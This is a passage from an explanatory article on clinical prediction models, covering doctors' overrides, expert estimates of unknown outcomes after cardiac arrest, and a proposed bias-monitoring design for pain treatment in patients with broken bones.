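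The system can also lose the data that would reveal its mistake. If overrides teach it to stop recommending opioids for a certain kind of patient, doctors no longer have those recommendations to accept or reject. Override rates then fall, which looks like success. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing back dropped recommendations and checking the system against guidelines.

They report no test of the whole method, which grew out of work on a single platform. They say it needs a fairness constraint before large-scale use. They designed it for chronic diseases, where the same clinician makes similar decisions for months and can see the results. It would fit a clinic for long-term pain better than an emergency department, where a doctor may never see the patient again.

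Overrides may be more useful for detecting bias than for training. If a system recommends the same drug for Black and White patients with the same pain score, and doctors reject it more often for Black patients, the hospital can see that the difference arises in the doctors' decisions. Ordinary prescribing records don't show this because they contain no recommendation to compare with the decision.

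### Asking experts what would have happened

When doctors' decisions prevent an outcome from being known, developers can ask experts to estimate it. Researchers have tried this with patients in a coma after their hearts stopped. If doctors expect no recovery and the family agrees to withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. A model trained on data that labels every such death a hopeless case will repeat the doctors' pessimism.

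In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues had 38 international experts review the cases of 1,431 patients from one American hospital who had died after a cardiac arrest. About 60% died after doctors withdrew life support, and the rest died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts discussed the facts of each case, then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. In 47.9%, the experts disagreed about whether it reached 1%. The reviews took 1,032 hours of expert time.

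*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used these estimates to train models. The data covered 1,068 "certain" patients, whose outcome was known, and 1,429 "uncertain" patients, who had only the experts' estimates. The researchers penalized their neural network for wrong predictions about the certain patients and for departing from the experts' average on the uncertain ones, and varied the strength of the second penalty. They also trained models with XGBoost, a standard method for tables of data.

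| Model | AUC, certain patients | Brier score, certain patients | Average distance from experts, uncertain patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 40.5 points |
| XGBoost, with expert estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16.4 points |
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41.0 points |
| Neural network, moderate expert influence | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12.2 points |
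| Neural network, strong expert influence | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5.3 points |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. Models that came closer to the experts on uncertain patients did worse on the certain ones. The AUC does not show this, because a model can rank patients well and still greatly underestimate every patient's chance of recovery.

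The loss of accuracy is large. About 68% of the certain patients recovered, so predicting a 68% chance for all of them would give a Brier score of about 0.22. The network with moderate expert influence did slightly worse than that, and the one with strong influence did much worse. Some of the loss may come from the weighting of outcomes, since Shen and colleagues also made poor outcomes count 8 times as much in the moderate network and 32 times as much in the strong one. The trade-off was milder in the XGBoost models. The models also used only nine basic facts about each patient, while the experts saw brain scans and recordings of brain activity. A model with more information might distinguish the two kinds of patient better, which would make the trade-off smaller.

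Matching the experts more closely is an improvement only if the experts are right, and Shen and colleagues don't claim that they are. Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, and the experts rated all of them as having a good chance. But nobody can run the same check on patients who died after doctors withdrew life support, because nobody knows whether they would have recovered. The experts also lacked this feedback when they learned their profession. If they are all too pessimistic, averaging their estimates won't help, and a stronger penalty will make the model more pessimistic too. The study collected no data on race, so it can't show whether the experts were more pessimistic about some groups than others.

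Developers could handle the unknown outcomes differently, but testing may not show which way is best. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) compared ten methods, some based on past decisions and some on the expert panel, using similar data. The models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6% of test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%. A family's decision might therefore depend on which model the hospital had chosen.

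Pain treatment is easier in one respect, because a patient who gets no drug can say an hour later how much it hurts. Experts would only have to estimate how that patient would have felt with the drug, though experts who underestimate a group's pain would probably also underestimate how much the drug would relieve it.

### A combined design for broken bones

The following design is illustrative and untested. It applies to the earlier example of 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients with broken long bones, and uses each source of information for a separate purpose.

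The patient's report determines the need for relief. A nurse asks every patient for a pain score on arrival and again an hour after the treatment decision, even if the patient received no treatment. The system uses the patient's score, so a doctor's low estimate of the pain doesn't affect the recommendation.

A guideline such as NICE's then determines the choice of drug and limits the risk. Where the guideline recommends caution, as with intravenous opioids for frail or older adults, the system sends the patient for review rather than refusing the drug automatically. This prevents the advice from becoming a fixed limit, which is what happened with the CDC's guideline.

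Experts decide the cases that the score and the guideline don't settle. They might review a patient with dementia who can't give a pain score, or one with failing kidneys and a past addiction. They don't see the patient's name or race, and they record their estimates of pain and risk separately from their recommendation so someone can check each estimate later. The treating doctor can override the system but has to give a reason.

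Finally, the hospital compares groups at every stage, from whether a nurse recorded a score to how much the pain fell. Suppose 500 White patients and 500 Black patients report severe pain. The system sends 50 from each group to the experts and recommends morphine for the other 450 in each. Doctors override the recommendation for 45 White patients and 90 Black patients, so 90% of the White patients and 80% of the Black patients recommended morphine get it.

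The system applied the same rule to both groups, so this gap arose after the recommendation. The reasons doctors gave for the overrides may show why. If the doctors mostly cited drug reactions missing from the charts for the additional overrides, the hospital needs better charts. If they mostly wrote that the patient didn't seem to be in much pain, they are behaving like doctor B. The developer shouldn't train on the overrides before finding out, or the system may learn that morphine is a worse choice for Black patients.

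The second pain score helps show whether the overrides were justified. If the 90 Black patients still report severe pain an hour later, the doctors who refused them morphine probably underestimated how much relief they needed. The score can also reveal errors that comparisons between groups would miss. If patients in both groups still report a 7 after receiving the treatment the guideline recommends, that treatment may be too weak for everyone.

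A small hospital would find this harder. If doctors treated both groups alike, a gap of 10 percentage points or more would almost never arise by chance with 450 patients in each group, but it would arise almost one time in five with 45. Comparing rare harms such as addiction would take far more patients, so hospitals would need to pool their data.

### Assumptions the design can't test

The design assumes that a pain score means the same thing in both groups. If Black patients more often exaggerate or understate their pain because they expect doctors to doubt them, treating equal scores equally would give them too much medication or too little. The hospital can't find out whether this happens by comparing scores, because it doesn't know whether equal scores reflect equal pain.

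Having experts review cases with the patient's race hidden also assumes that the experts don't share an error about those cases. Hiding race prevents some errors, but it doesn't correct a belief that people with a past addiction exaggerate their pain. For a patient with dementia, there may be no reliable pain score to check the experts against.

Data about the patients who got morphine can't show how the others would have fared with it. If reviewers almost never approve it for frail patients, the records will contain hardly any frail patients who took it and did well, and the caution will seem justified. A careful trial could test whether it is, but ordinary monitoring couldn't. No amount of monitoring can determine how much risk of addiction is worth accepting for a given degree of relief.

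Monitoring also covers only the groups that a hospital records. In Jehle and colleagues' fracture data, about a fifth of patients had no recorded race. A hospital that doesn't record homelessness couldn't find out whether its doctors override the system more often for homeless patients.
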